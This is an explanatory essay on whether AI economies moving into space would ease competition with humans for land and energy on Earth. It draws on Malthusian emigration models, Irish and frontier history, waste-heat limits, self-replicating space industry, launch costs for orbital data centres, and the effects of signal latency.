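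In a chapter on emigration in the later editions of his essay on population, Malthus argued that emigration could give a crowded country only partial and temporary relief, though it looked like the natural and obvious remedy. Settling a new country was expensive and dangerous, and the poor could rarely pay for it themselves. Even if they could, the population at home would grow to replace them.

The Malthusian equations from the first section make the objection precise. Let $e$ be the share of the population that leaves each year. Population now holds steady when births equal deaths plus departures, and solving for the wage gives

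$$w = w^* + \frac{e}{\gamma+\delta}$$

where $w^*$ is the steady wage without emigration, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ measure how strongly births and deaths respond to wages. Emigration does raise the wage of those who stay, but only for as long as people keep leaving. If there is a single wave and nobody follows, the wage rises at first and then drifts back to $w^*$.

How fast it drifts back depends on the same responses. Half of the gain disappears in about $0.69/(\beta(\gamma+\delta))$ years, where $\beta$ measures how sharply wages fall as population grows. As an invented example, if $\beta$ were 0.5 and a 10% rise in wages added 0.2 percentage points to yearly population growth, half of the gain would remain after about seventy years. Franklin and Malthus could therefore both be right about the long run, and an emigrant's brothers and nephews could still end up better off.

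Europe as a whole clearly replaced the people it lost to emigration. Its population grew from about 192 million in 1800 to 423 million in 1900, although the departure of tens of millions slowed that growth. Europeans became richer over that century mainly because output grew faster than population.

In Ireland, where emigration was heaviest, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda estimated that births replaced somewhat less than half of those who left. Counties that had sent more emigrants had higher birth rates within marriage in 1911. Boyer and colleagues calculated that without emigration, Ireland would have had about 9.8 million people in 1911 if birth rates had stayed the same, or about 6.5 million if they had been lower by half the emigration rate. It actually had about 4.4 million, so even by the lower estimate, emigration had reduced the population by some two million.

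In *Of Population* (1820), a reply to Malthus, the philosopher William Godwin used Spain as evidence that a country's population might not recover from emigration. He quoted a historian who wrote that Spaniards had abandoned their trades to seek wealth in the colonies, strengthening the colonies and weakening Spain. The historian also blamed Philip III for expelling nearly a million of his most industrious subjects. Because the expulsion and other causes the historian did not mention also played a part, Spain shows little about the effect of emigration alone. It does suggest that a population can recover only if the economy at home can still support more people.

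Populations therefore refilled where few people left compared with the number born, and where higher pay led to larger families. They did not refill where people left faster than families could replace them, as in Ireland. Refilling also weakened once richer parents began to choose smaller families. The same comparison of departures and births applies to proposals to send surplus humans to space.

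### The people already on the frontier

Turner called western land free, but people lived on it. He described the frontier as the line "between savagery and civilization" and left out what those people gained or lost. Franklin had at least acknowledged them, writing that America was "chiefly occupied by Indians", who lived mostly by hunting, and that a hunter needs more land to live on than a farmer or a gardener does. He concluded that America had room for many more people.

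The land that relieved population pressure in Europe and the eastern states came from Native nations. They sold some of it to settlers, and governments took much of the rest through war and treaties signed under threat. In the 1830s the US government forced the Cherokee and other southeastern nations to move west of the Mississippi, and thousands of them died on the way. Diseases from Europe killed many more. The 1890 census, after which the government declared the frontier closed, counted about 250,000 American Indians. Most scholars think that several million people lived in what is now the United States before Europeans arrived.

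Nobody lives on the asteroids, so AIs that expand into space would not repeat this there. The precedent applies to Earth instead, where a company that wants to run more AIs can reach deserts and farmland long before it can reach an asteroid. Franklin's reasoning about hunters would apply to human farmers. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Ordinary solar panels covering that much land would supply about 80 kilowatts, enough for 800 AIs at 100 watts each. Anyone who believes that land should go to whoever can support the most workers on it would have to conclude that the AIs should have it.

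### When an outlet brings relief

These cases suggest four conditions under which an outlet relieves pressure at home.

A frontier can relieve population pressure only if the passage is cheap. Kane and Danhof thought cost was the main thing keeping eastern labourers out of the West. In Europe, according to a history that Croaking Cassandra quotes, poverty at first held back migration from the poorest regions of the south and east, which had the most to gain. The equivalent for AIs is the extra cost of putting a computer and its power supply in orbit instead of on the ground.

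A frontier also has to take people in fast enough to relieve pressure at home. When the potato crop failed in Ireland in the 1840s, America had plenty of land and ships were already crossing the Atlantic, but about a million people still died. Emigration then soared and raised the wages of the survivors' children. Human populations grow slowly enough that emigration can usually catch up over a few decades. A population of AIs that doubled every year would allow much less time.

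Numbers at home must not grow back as quickly as people leave.

Finally, the gain has to reach the people who stay, and they do not all share in it equally. Emigration raised the wages of Irish labourers but left Irish landowners with much less rent than they would otherwise have collected. If expansion into space eased the demand for land on Earth, human tenants would gain, as the labourers did, and human landowners would lose, as the landlords did. A person who had lost her job to AI and lived on the rent from a few fields might be worse off when the AIs went elsewhere, though her food and electricity would be cheaper.

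### Copies do not leave

Emigration relieves pressure at home only if the places emigrants leave are not refilled. A man who sailed from Cork to Boston gave up a job, housing and food that someone else could then use. Sending an AI to an asteroid would vacate no place at all, because only a copy of the file travels and the original keeps running in the same building, so no land or power is freed however many copies leave.

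Deleting the originals would not help much. An AI's file takes up almost no room. The land and power go to the computer that runs it, which stays on Earth, and its owner will load another copy onto it. In the equation above, $e$ is therefore zero no matter how many AIs go to space, and so is the gain to those who stay.

If companies went further and launched the computers themselves, that would be real emigration, because it would free land and power on the ground. But copying makes $\gamma$ enormous, and the gain from any steady outflow shrinks as $\gamma$ grows. Factories would replace the computers as soon as the vacated sites became profitable to use. Ireland took a generation to replace even half of its emigrants, whereas a data centre takes a year or two to build.

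Relief on Earth can come only from capital and growth going elsewhere, so that money that would have paid for the next computer in Texas pays for one in orbit. European investors before the First World War also moved their capital abroad, which weakened the relief for workers at home because machines that might have employed them went to the New World. For people who compete with AIs for land and electricity, an outflow of capital would instead increase the relief, because the machines use up the land. People whose jobs still depended on working alongside those machines would lose from the outflow, as European workers did.

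Sending part of the investment to space only delays the pressure on Earth's resources. Suppose that an AI economy on Earth doubles every year by reinvesting its own earnings, and that it begins to put half of its new investment into space. The part of the economy on Earth would then double every two years. Energy use on Earth would have to double thirteen times to equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet, which would take 26 years instead of 13. If nine-tenths of the investment went to space, it would take 130 years. Growth on Earth stops only when no investor can make more by building there than in space, so one company with cheap desert land and a power line is enough to keep it going.

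Exports from space could also relieve pressure on Earth, as American wheat did in Europe. Computers in orbit can do work for customers on the ground and send the results by radio. If this work were cheap enough, companies would stop building data centres on Earth, and the old ones would close as they wore out. That would relieve the pressure even though no AI had left Earth. American wheat relieved Europe because growing it on the prairie and shipping it across an ocean cost less than growing it in much of Europe. Orbital computers would likewise have to be cheaper than those on the ground, even with the cost of launching them included.

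## Would industry in space be ready before Earth was full?

Cheap sites in orbit would help people on Earth only if they became available before machines had taken most of the land and power on the ground. The separation view therefore depends on how fast off-world industry grows compared with the AI economy on Earth. Off-world industry here means mines, power plants, factories and computers in space that can build more of themselves.

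### How much energy use Earth can take

Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, roughly 70% of what reaches it, and keeps a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. If machines released extra heat equal to 1% of that, or $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ watts, the planet would warm until it radiated 1% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so 1% more radiation requires a temperature about 0.25% higher. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin, so the warming would be about 0.6°C.

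Feedbacks would make the warming larger, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. The waste heat would come to 2.4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' best estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. In proportion, 2.4 watts would give nearly 2°C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. A reasonable waste-heat limit is 60 times the energy humans use now, or about six doublings, though nothing abrupt happens at that level.

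The limit applies most clearly to nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar panels are more complicated because the ground beneath them was already absorbing sunlight. Desert sand reflects about a third of that sunlight and a panel about a tenth. In sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of desert panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand did and supplies 40 watts of electricity, so it adds slightly more heat than it delivers power. Over dark forest or ocean, a panel adds almost no heat. An economy running on panels in dark places could therefore go past six doublings, but it would take the land that people and other species live on, and panels would cover all the world's land at the 300-fold growth worked out earlier, a little over eight doublings.

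| Doubling time of energy use | Heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Panels cover all land |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 months | 8 months |
| One year | 6 years | 8 years |
| Five years | 30 years | 41 years |
| Fifteen years | 90 years | 123 years |

The two columns are close together, so the exact limit matters little. Each extra doubling that Earth can support adds only one doubling time before it is full.

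The starting point matters more. The table starts from all human energy use, but if only the AI sector's use doubles, the base is much smaller. The world's data centres drew about 50 gigawatts on average in 2024. Their use would need nearly nine doublings to match humanity's present 20 terawatts, and another six to reach the limit. At one doubling a year, that would take fifteen years instead of six.

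### How fast industry could double

Hanson bases his case for very fast growth on history. In a talk on his book, he said that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged and every thousand years when they farmed, and that it now doubles every fifteen years. Each change to a faster rate took less time than one doubling at the old rate. If the pattern continued, another change would come within about a century and leave the economy doubling roughly every month for a year or two. *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a page on Hanson's university website, states that a technology can cause such a change only if it greatly raises the return on the world's worst investment project, so it must improve nearly every kind of capital.

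Present-day factories are a firmer basis for extrapolation than two past transitions, which don't show how a factory could copy itself in a month. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If everything they made were more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years, or in a year and a half if each new factory started producing immediately. Factories also need mines, power lines and roads, which would lengthen the doubling time. But capable AI could shorten it by running every factory as well as the best-managed ones run now. If that made factories two to four times as productive, the doubling time would be between six months and a year.

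Growth could speed up over time. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production. If the cost of robots halved with every three doublings, and a robot economy started with a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take a year and a half. The economy would reach the waste-heat limit after four and a half years instead of six. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so no physical law prevents machines from copying themselves that fast, although nobody knows how to build them.

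Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the economics of advanced AI, gave a similar range on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2018). He thought a robotic economy with plenty of untapped minerals and energy could double its equipment in months, and perhaps in weeks or days. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AIs doing research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that industry would then expand explosively too. They expect progress to speed up most in mathematics and software, and least in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

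That unevenness weakens the separation view. Rockets, reactors and mining machines need physical tests, and machines for asteroids need them in a place that is hard to reach, while improving the software for running AIs on Earth takes only more computers.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that growth would be nearly this fast. According to a comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, Caplan thinks ems would at most double the present growth rate, because regulation, zoning and competition for resources would hold them back. At that rate, the economy would double every seven or eight years and reach the waste-heat limit in about 45 years. The commenter wondered whether Caplan would think differently about an economy based mainly in space, where those constraints would have little effect at first. They would still apply to the factories and launch sites on Earth needed to build the first space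 industry, so if Caplan is right, both growth on Earth and the move into space would be slower.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known schedule for building industry in space comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper examines whether a civilisation could send probes to millions of galaxies, which would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours. To collect that energy, it proposes taking apart the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a great number of collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much of its light.

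Dismantling Mercury would start with one square kilometre of solar collectors. Their electricity would power machines that dig up rock, launch it into space and turn it into more collectors, which would provide power for faster digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a collector converts a third of the sunlight into electricity, that a tenth of the electricity goes into lifting material off the planet, that half of Mercury's mass is usable, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On those assumptions, dismantling the planet would take 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

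Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,100 watts per square metre, of which a collector would supply about 300 watts for lifting rock. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make collectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre. Making one square metre would require lifting 8 kilograms of rock, which takes about 70 million joules. A collector would supply that much energy in less than three days, and in five years it would supply enough to lift the rock for nearly 700 more. Six of these five-year rounds would turn one square kilometre of collectors into the whole swarm. That is one doubling every six or seven months, and because nearly all of that time is spent on processing, faster factories would shorten the schedule a great deal.

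The paper uses "exploratory engineering", a method of working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly reach. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task, and it predicts that self-copying machines will be developed "over the next few millennia". The 31 years start only when such machines exist. The most detailed design it cites, by Robert Freitas in 1980, is for a 500-tonne machine that would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would gather its fuel slowly.

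The Quantum Milkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, likes the exercise but criticises the Mercury plan, which has a serious problem with heat. Lifting most of the planet in four years takes about $10^{22}$ watts. If waste heat equal to just 1% of that reached the ground, Mercury's surface would settle at about 2,000°C, hot enough to melt iron. The schedule also assumes that millions of machines can coordinate without slowing one another down.

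These objections mostly concern the final years, and relief for Earth would not need a complete swarm. At Mercury's distance, collectors producing $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ watts, the same as Earth's waste-heat limit, would cover about 400,000 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Germany. Mercury already absorbs over a hundred times that much power from the Sun, so overheating would not be a problem at that stage. On this schedule, the swarm would reach that size after two rounds, or ten years. The self-copying factory is the harder requirement, and no one has built one even on Earth, where parts and repair crews are close by.

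### Why investors might wait

A factory in space also has to compete for money with a factory on Earth. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that a fast-growing economy would put off slow projects. A trip to Mars takes about seven months. If the economy doubles every month, the same money invested at home would have grown 128-fold before the ship landed. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Hanson says the era "all happens on Earth" because travel to other planets is far too slow for minds that run so fast. In *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em*, an episode of the Economic Rockstar podcast, he says he expects space colonisation to come only after the burst of growth.

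If a trip takes time $\tau$ and money on Earth doubles every $D$, the gain an investor gives up by sending it is $2^{\tau/D}$.

| Destination and approximate travel time | Doubling every month | Every year | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 3 days | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Mercury, 3.5 months | 11 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| Mars, 7 months | 128 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Asteroid belt, 15 months | 33,000 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

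The travel time to Mercury is for a direct flight, but real spacecraft take longer because they have to lose so much speed. NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years. Even so, the argument is strong only at doubling times of a few months or less, and only for distant places. It hardly applies to the Moon or to Earth orbit, which a rocket reaches in minutes.

The 128-fold loss also assumes that Earth still has room for seven more doublings. With room for six, an investor can lose at most a 64-fold gain, and one who sends a ship on the day Earth fills up loses nothing. Suppose she invests on Earth until time $s$ and then moves everything into space, where money doubles every $D'$. By a later date $H$ it will have grown by

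$$2^{s/D} \times 2^{(H-s-\tau)/D'}$$

She loses the travel time $\tau$ no matter when she leaves, so that loss gives her no reason to delay. She should leave at once if space offers faster growth, but if Earth does, she should stay until Earth's growth slows. Hanson finds something similar for colonists leaving a star.

Earth will probably offer faster growth than space for most of the period before it is full. Shulman points out that self-copying robots and cheap solar cells would be more profitable on Earth first, and that space becomes more attractive as energy use nears terrestrial limits. Fast growth also raises interest rates, which lowers the present value of projects that pay off slowly. According to a table on Reflective Disequilibrium, money due in ten years keeps 48% of its value at an interest rate of 7%. In an economy that doubles every year, it keeps 0.1%. Interest rates would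 fall once growth hit its limits, but by then tenants and farmers would already be bidding against the machines. Private investors would have little reason to build space industry early enough to prevent this.

Some investors would still invest before Earth was full. Land prices rise well before then, and a firm that expects a rush into orbit can profit by having a launch site ready. A government could also pay for the first factories in space, as governments have paid for most space exploration so far.

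### Could fast growth build a Dyson swarm?

The obvious reply to Hanson is that an economy doubling every month could also build things in space very quickly. A commenter on Overcoming Bias used world cement production, then about two billion tonnes a year, as a measure of how much material industry can process. Solar cells can be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The commenter calculated that if industry doubled every month, it would make enough of them to surround the Sun in about two years. Ems would also have good reason to develop faster ships, perhaps with fusion engines or sails pushed by lasers.

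The arithmetic is roughly right. A shell of silicon that thin, at Earth's distance from the Sun, would weigh about $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ kilograms. Production that started at two billion tonnes a year and doubled every month would reach that total in a little over two and a half years.

But most of the roughly thirty doublings needed could not take place on Earth, where energy use reaches the waste-heat limit after six. Earth could not launch the finished cells either. Lifting that mass out of Earth's gravity takes at least $4 \times 10^{28}$ joules, which is a million years of Earth's entire energy use at the waste-heat limit. The calculation works only if mines and factories in space are also doubling every month. So it shows how fast off-world industry could grow once it existed, but not that anyone could start it in time.

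Another comment in the discussion answered that there would not be enough time, because the em era would last only a year or two. But Hanson's timescale does not fit well with the waste-heat limit, because twelve monthly doublings would raise human energy use to the equivalent of nearly half the sunlight that reaches Earth. It fits better if the em sector starts small. If the sector started with the power that data centres use today and doubled it every month, it would reach the limit in about fifteen months.

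### Orbital computing in 2026

Companies have already begun to put computers in orbit, while Earth is still far from full. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's H100 processors, a chip common in data centres. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Musk has said "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two or three years.

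Starcloud's founders first considered collecting solar power in orbit and beaming it down, the company's head, Philip Johnston, says in *Greetings, Earthlings*, an interview published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. They dropped the idea because most of the energy is lost on the way, and decided to put computers next to the panels instead, since most new power projects on Earth were for data centres anyway. Johnston has a company to promote, but his choice also makes sense for the climate. Power beamed to the ground ends up as heat on Earth and counts towards the waste-heat limit, whereas a computer in orbit radiates its heat into space.

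Independent opinion is more cautious. Experts interviewed by The Intercept (2026) said that doing anything in space remains far more expensive and difficult than doing it on the ground, and some questioned the point. One said that with enough money "you could absolutely put GPUs in space", meaning the processors that run AI. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) lists several obstacles, including launch costs, the difficulty of repairs and upgrades, and the need for very large radiators.

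The most thorough independent cost study is *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It attributes the case for orbit mainly to cheaper energy, and also to fewer permits. Its lead author, the physicist Avi Parrack, discussed in Forethought's newsletter why orbital data centres depend on Starship, SpaceX's new giant rocket, cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less. He thinks cooling may not be a major problem, which agrees with the earlier estimate of how much radiator a panel needs.

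Launch prices have fallen a long way but not that far. A reader of Overcoming Bias listed them as $54,000 a kilogram for the Space Shuttle, $2,700 for SpaceX's Falcon 9, $1,400 for its larger Falcon Heavy, and about $270 for Starship. The Starship figure is SpaceX's target, not a price that customers have paid.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold is near $100 a kilogram. Suppose an orbital data centre weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies, which is optimistic. Launching one kilowatt of capacity then costs $27,000 at the Falcon 9 price and $1,000 at $100 a kilogram. On the ground, a kilowatt of electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $2,600 over five years. Launch must therefore cost less than about $260 a kilogram for orbit to be cheaper, and much less to cover radiators, shielding and failed chips that nobody is there to replace. Processors also cost tens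 of thousands of dollars per kilowatt, so even free electricity would save only a small part of the total cost. The saving would matter more if AI factories made chips cheap, leaving land and power as the main expenses.

Forecasts of launch prices differ widely. A reader's critique in Forethought's newsletter gives the conservative case of the report it discusses as $250 a kilogram and the optimistic case as $50, with orbital data centres becoming competitive at around $100, possibly within three to five years. The reader thought this far too optimistic and gave less than a 5% chance that launches would cost $100 a kilogram, or that Starship would fly daily, by 2032. Neither forecast has much of a track record. The reader doubts the timing more than whether prices could fall that far, and a price of $100 in 2040 would still be early for an economy that doubled every five years.

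Cheap launches alone would not provide enough relief for Earth. If each of SpaceX's proposed satellites supplied 100 kilowatts, a million of them would supply 100 gigawatts, about twice what the world's data centres used in 2024. That is one twelve-thousandth of the waste-heat limit. Supplying as much power as the limit would take 12 billion tonnes of hardware at 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Rockets carrying 100 tonnes each, with a thousand launches a day, would need more than three hundred years to put that much hardware into space.

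The mass would have to come from the Moon, asteroids or Mercury instead. Another reader of Overcoming Bias proposed sending a small robot that builds a large factory from local material, which then makes more small robots. To encourage this, the reader suggested prizes for the lightest package of equipment that could build 100 robots on Earth from the kind of raw material found on Mars or the Moon. An orbital data centre built in and launched from Texas advances that goal only indirectly, by funding cheaper rockets.

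### When a gap opens

All the human-made objects now in Earth orbit, including dead satellites and spent rocket stages, weigh about 15,000 tonnes. Growing from there to 12 billion tonnes takes about twenty doublings, while energy use on Earth needs only six doublings to reach the waste-heat limit. If both grew at the same pace from the same day, space industry would be ready fourteen doubling times after Earth was full. Space industry could grow faster, because a large economy on Earth would be paying for it. The other case in the table below assumes that self-copying machines already exist and that the Mercury schedule starts today.

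| Doubling time on Earth | Earth reaches the waste-heat limit | Gap if space grows at the same pace | Gap on the Mercury schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 months | 14 months | 9.5 years |
| One year | 6 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| Five years | 30 years | 70 years | none |

The Mercury schedule takes ten years. Filling Earth takes six doublings, which is also ten years if each takes twenty months. With faster doublings, Earth fills up before space is ready. Slower doublings leave enough time, provided that work in space starts early. If nobody starts until Earth is full, the gap is ten years whatever the doubling time. If the AI sector has to grow from its present size, filling Earth takes fifteen doublings, and the threshold falls to eight months.

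Real industries grow more slowly than the Mercury schedule. The world's solar capacity has doubled about every two and a third years since 2000, exceptionally fast for heavy equipment. At that pace, twenty doublings take about 46 years. Earth would fill up first unless growth there had a doubling time of nearly eight years or longer. Even with a five-year doubling time, Earth would be full about sixteen years before industry in space was ready.

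If Earth fills up before industry in space is ready, the length of the gap in years can be misleading, because pressure builds faster in a faster economy. If nothing restrained it, demand would grow about 16,000-fold in fourteen months at monthly doubling, or in fourteen years at yearly doubling. On a full Earth it could not grow that much, so the unmet demand would raise bids for land and power. The fourteen-month gap would give tenants and governments far less time to respond, since a legislature might pass only one or two budgets in that time.

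At today's growth rate, Earth would not be full for most of a century, and industry in space could well be ready by then. The physicist Tom Murphy writes in Do the Math's *Why Not Space?* that many readers answered his calculations about endless energy growth by pointing to space. He does not claim that they are wrong about the distant future, but he worries that expecting an escape into space keeps people from dealing with nearer problems. If an AI economy doubled every year, Earth would be full in about six years, and a government that had counted on space to relieve the pressure would probably not have limits on land or energy use ready in time.

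## Would an AI economy have to stay near Earth?

Cheap sites in space would attract few AIs if working there cut them off from their customers and from one another. Latency, the delay in sending a signal, cannot be less than the distance divided by the speed of light. Firms and workers also gain from being near each other for reasons mostly unrelated to latency. These two factors might keep AIs on the ground long after land and energy there had become expensive.

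### How long a signal takes

Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in glass fibre. A message therefore takes about 3 milliseconds to reach a satellite 500 kilometres overhead and return, the same as for a data centre 330 kilometres away by cable. The round trip takes 2.6 seconds to the Moon and between 6 and 45 minutes to Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits.

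People can work around delays like these, but software that thinks faster would lose more by waiting. Hanson expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so they would do a day's thinking in 86 seconds. The table shows how long each delay would seem to such a mind, and to one running at a million times human speed.

| Distance | Signal there and back | At 1,000 times human speed | At a million times |
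|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km of cable | 0.01 milliseconds | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Low orbit, 500 km up | 3.3 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds | 56 minutes |
| Other side of the world by cable | 0.2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up | 0.24 seconds | 4 minutes | 2.8 days |
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 to 31 days | 12 to 85 years |

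A signal from New York reaches low orbit sooner than it reaches Singapore. Latency is a reason to prefer low orbit to Mars, but it doesn't favor sites on the ground, such as Texas, over low orbit.

There is also a lot of room for solar collectors near Earth. A disc of collectors with a radius of one light-second, about three-quarters of the distance to the Moon, would catch some 2,200 times as much sunlight as Earth does. If the collectors turned a quarter of it into electricity, they would supply 80,000 times the power that Earth can use before it reaches the waste-heat limit. An AI economy that had reached that limit on Earth could therefore move into space, double its energy use sixteen more times, and still be within a two-second signal round trip of every customer on Earth.

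### Hanson's em cities

Hanson thinks ems would crowd into a few very dense cities. He estimates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Human reaction time is roughly a tenth of a second, so the equivalent for these ems is a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back.

Ems in the same city could meet without travelling, because their brains would stay in racks and exchange signals. Traffic is one of the main limits on the growth of human cities, so em cities could become much larger. Coolant pipes would take up about half their volume. In his blog post *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson puts office work in the hot centre, and mining, harvesting and manufacturing outside it, where more ems would have small physical bodies.

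Hanson expects ems (emulated human minds) to stay on Earth because anything that requires moving matter would seem painfully slow to them. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's delivery across town would seem to take six weeks, a three-day flight to the Moon eight years, and a seven-month flight to Mars nearly six centuries.

The obstacle is smaller than these numbers suggest. An em doesn't have to experience the flight, since a ship can carry it as a stored file and switch it on at arrival. The main cost is the growth an investor gives up during the flight, which hardly depends on how fast the workers think.

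Firms could also choose how fast to run their ems. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so for the same money a firm could run one em at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 ems at human speed. Human-speed ems on the Moon could talk to Earth as easily as the Apollo astronauts did. In *Variations*, a chapter of his book, Hanson expects typical speeds to fall gradually as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them.

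### Cannell's argument for growing inwards

Jacob Cannell, a contributor to LessWrong, goes further in *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*. He argues that minds a million times faster than ours could talk in real time only with others in the same building, and that their cultures would drift apart. He compares the time a message takes with the time a basic step of thought takes. A message around the world now takes a few hundred times as long as a neuron takes to fire, which is fast enough for conversation. For the faster minds, the ratio would be about $10^8$, which Cannell likens to communication in the Roman Empire or in America before the telegraph.

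Cannell concludes that the speed of light pushes complexity "inwards, not outwards". Money for a voyage to another star could instead buy smaller and faster chips, which bring a return sooner, and each improvement in chips makes the voyage a worse investment. He thinks this might never change.

His historical comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well, because Rome and the early United States both expanded enormously while their messages travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship. The investment argument is better, but it depends on chips continuing to improve. One commenter objected that inward growth has to end because a small space can hold only so much information. The commenter added that a civilisation that refused to gather resources elsewhere would reach its limit sooner. Others pointed out that an AI can wait, and that a single expansionist AI would make the preferences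 of the rest irrelevant.

Keith Henson, who helped found a society in the 1970s to promote O'Neill's space colonies, came to a similar view. *Henson On Ems*, another of Hanson's posts, quotes Henson's calculation that a community can be no more than about 300 metres in radius if ems run a million times faster than people and tolerate a two-second delay in conversation. Henson thought about 28 million ems would fit into such a sphere, deep in the ocean for cooling, and he saw no future for Moon-sized computers.

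Hanson replied that most ems could not afford to run a million times faster at a million times the cost. He also thought Henson had misread history, because cities have grown as far as people can commute in an hour, and peoples who waited weeks for a letter still shared a culture. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a wait of 4 to 31 days for a reply from Mars. Nineteenth-century merchants waited about as long for news from across the Atlantic and still did a great deal of business.

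Some work requires very short communication delays. Financial trading firms, for example, put their computers next to the exchange's because prices change faster than a signal can arrive from far away. But such work is a small part of an economy, and distant places can have their own exchanges, as London and Chicago do.

### What firms gain from crowding together

Firms and workers gain from being near one another, and economists call these gains agglomeration economies. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson reports that a city with twice the population produces about 10% more per person. It has 21% more patents per person, 11% shorter roads and 9% shorter electrical cables, but also 12% more crime and 34% higher congestion costs. Urban economists more often put the productivity gain at 3 to 8%, and lower when they account for the fact that able people tend to move to big cities.

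If each doubling of a city's size raises output per head by 10%, a city a thousand times larger than another, or about ten doublings, produces 2.6 times as much per head. At 5%, it produces 1.6 times as much. The first AIs in space would be like the smaller city, producing less per head than AIs on Earth.

Whether those figures apply to AIs depends on what causes the gains. One cause is that a large city can support specialised suppliers that a small town cannot. AIs would still benefit from this wherever they need physical things. A data centre needs spare chips, pumps and transformers, and someone to fit them, and one in orbit might wait months for a replacement part. Suppliers of pure software, however, could serve AIs on the Moon from Earth.

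Large cities also help firms find the right workers, and workers find the right jobs. Copying removes most of this advantage. A company on the Moon that needs the best AI contract lawyer can receive a copy of her by radio or laser. In 2013 NASA tested a laser that carried 622 million bits a second from lunar orbit to Earth. At that rate, a trillion-byte AI would take about three and a half hours to send.

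Workers in cities also learn from each other, often face to face, and Hanson's 15-kilometre limit assumes that ems would too. An AI has more ways to learn, because engineers can train one copy and distribute the result, and a firm can send a short-lived copy to hold a long conversation on Mars and report back. This would replace some of the learning that now happens in offices. An em, being a copy of a human mind, could not merge the visiting copy's memories into its own, but an AI of a different design might be able to.

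Agglomeration among AIs would therefore depend more on factories, repair crews and power lines than it does among people. That favours Earth at first, because they are all here, but there is less reason to expect AIs to stay once industry in space can make its own parts.

### How close together do today's AI computers have to be?

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting its billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters. The chips that share the work usually have to synchronise each adjustment before starting the next. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in linking chips, and the company's engineers stacked the machines on two floors in a new data centre near Atlanta to shorten the cables between them.

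The company has nevertheless linked that building by fibre to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, because the largest training jobs need more power and space than one site can provide. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States that already have spare power, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch of training data would take about five seconds to process. The sites would then exchange results in less than a quarter of a second, of which only 24 milliseconds would be signal delay. Training would take at most 5% longer, and the network would cost $410 million, less than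 1% of the cost of the buildings.

A ring of satellites around Earth at a height of 500 kilometres would be 43,000 kilometres long. Light would travel that distance in 144 milliseconds, within the quarter-second allowance. Capacity is a harder problem. Epoch AI's network carries 6 million gigabits a second between neighbouring sites, while each laser link on today's Starlink satellites carries 100 to 200 gigabits a second, so every satellite cluster would need tens of thousands of links. If part of the work were done on the Moon, signal travel alone would add 2.6 seconds to each five-second batch.

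A method called DiLoCo lets sites exchange results less often by having each one train by itself for many batches before they combine what they have learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can go up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. At five seconds a batch, the sites would exchange results every 42 minutes, about as long as a message takes to travel to Mars and back when the planet is farthest from Earth.

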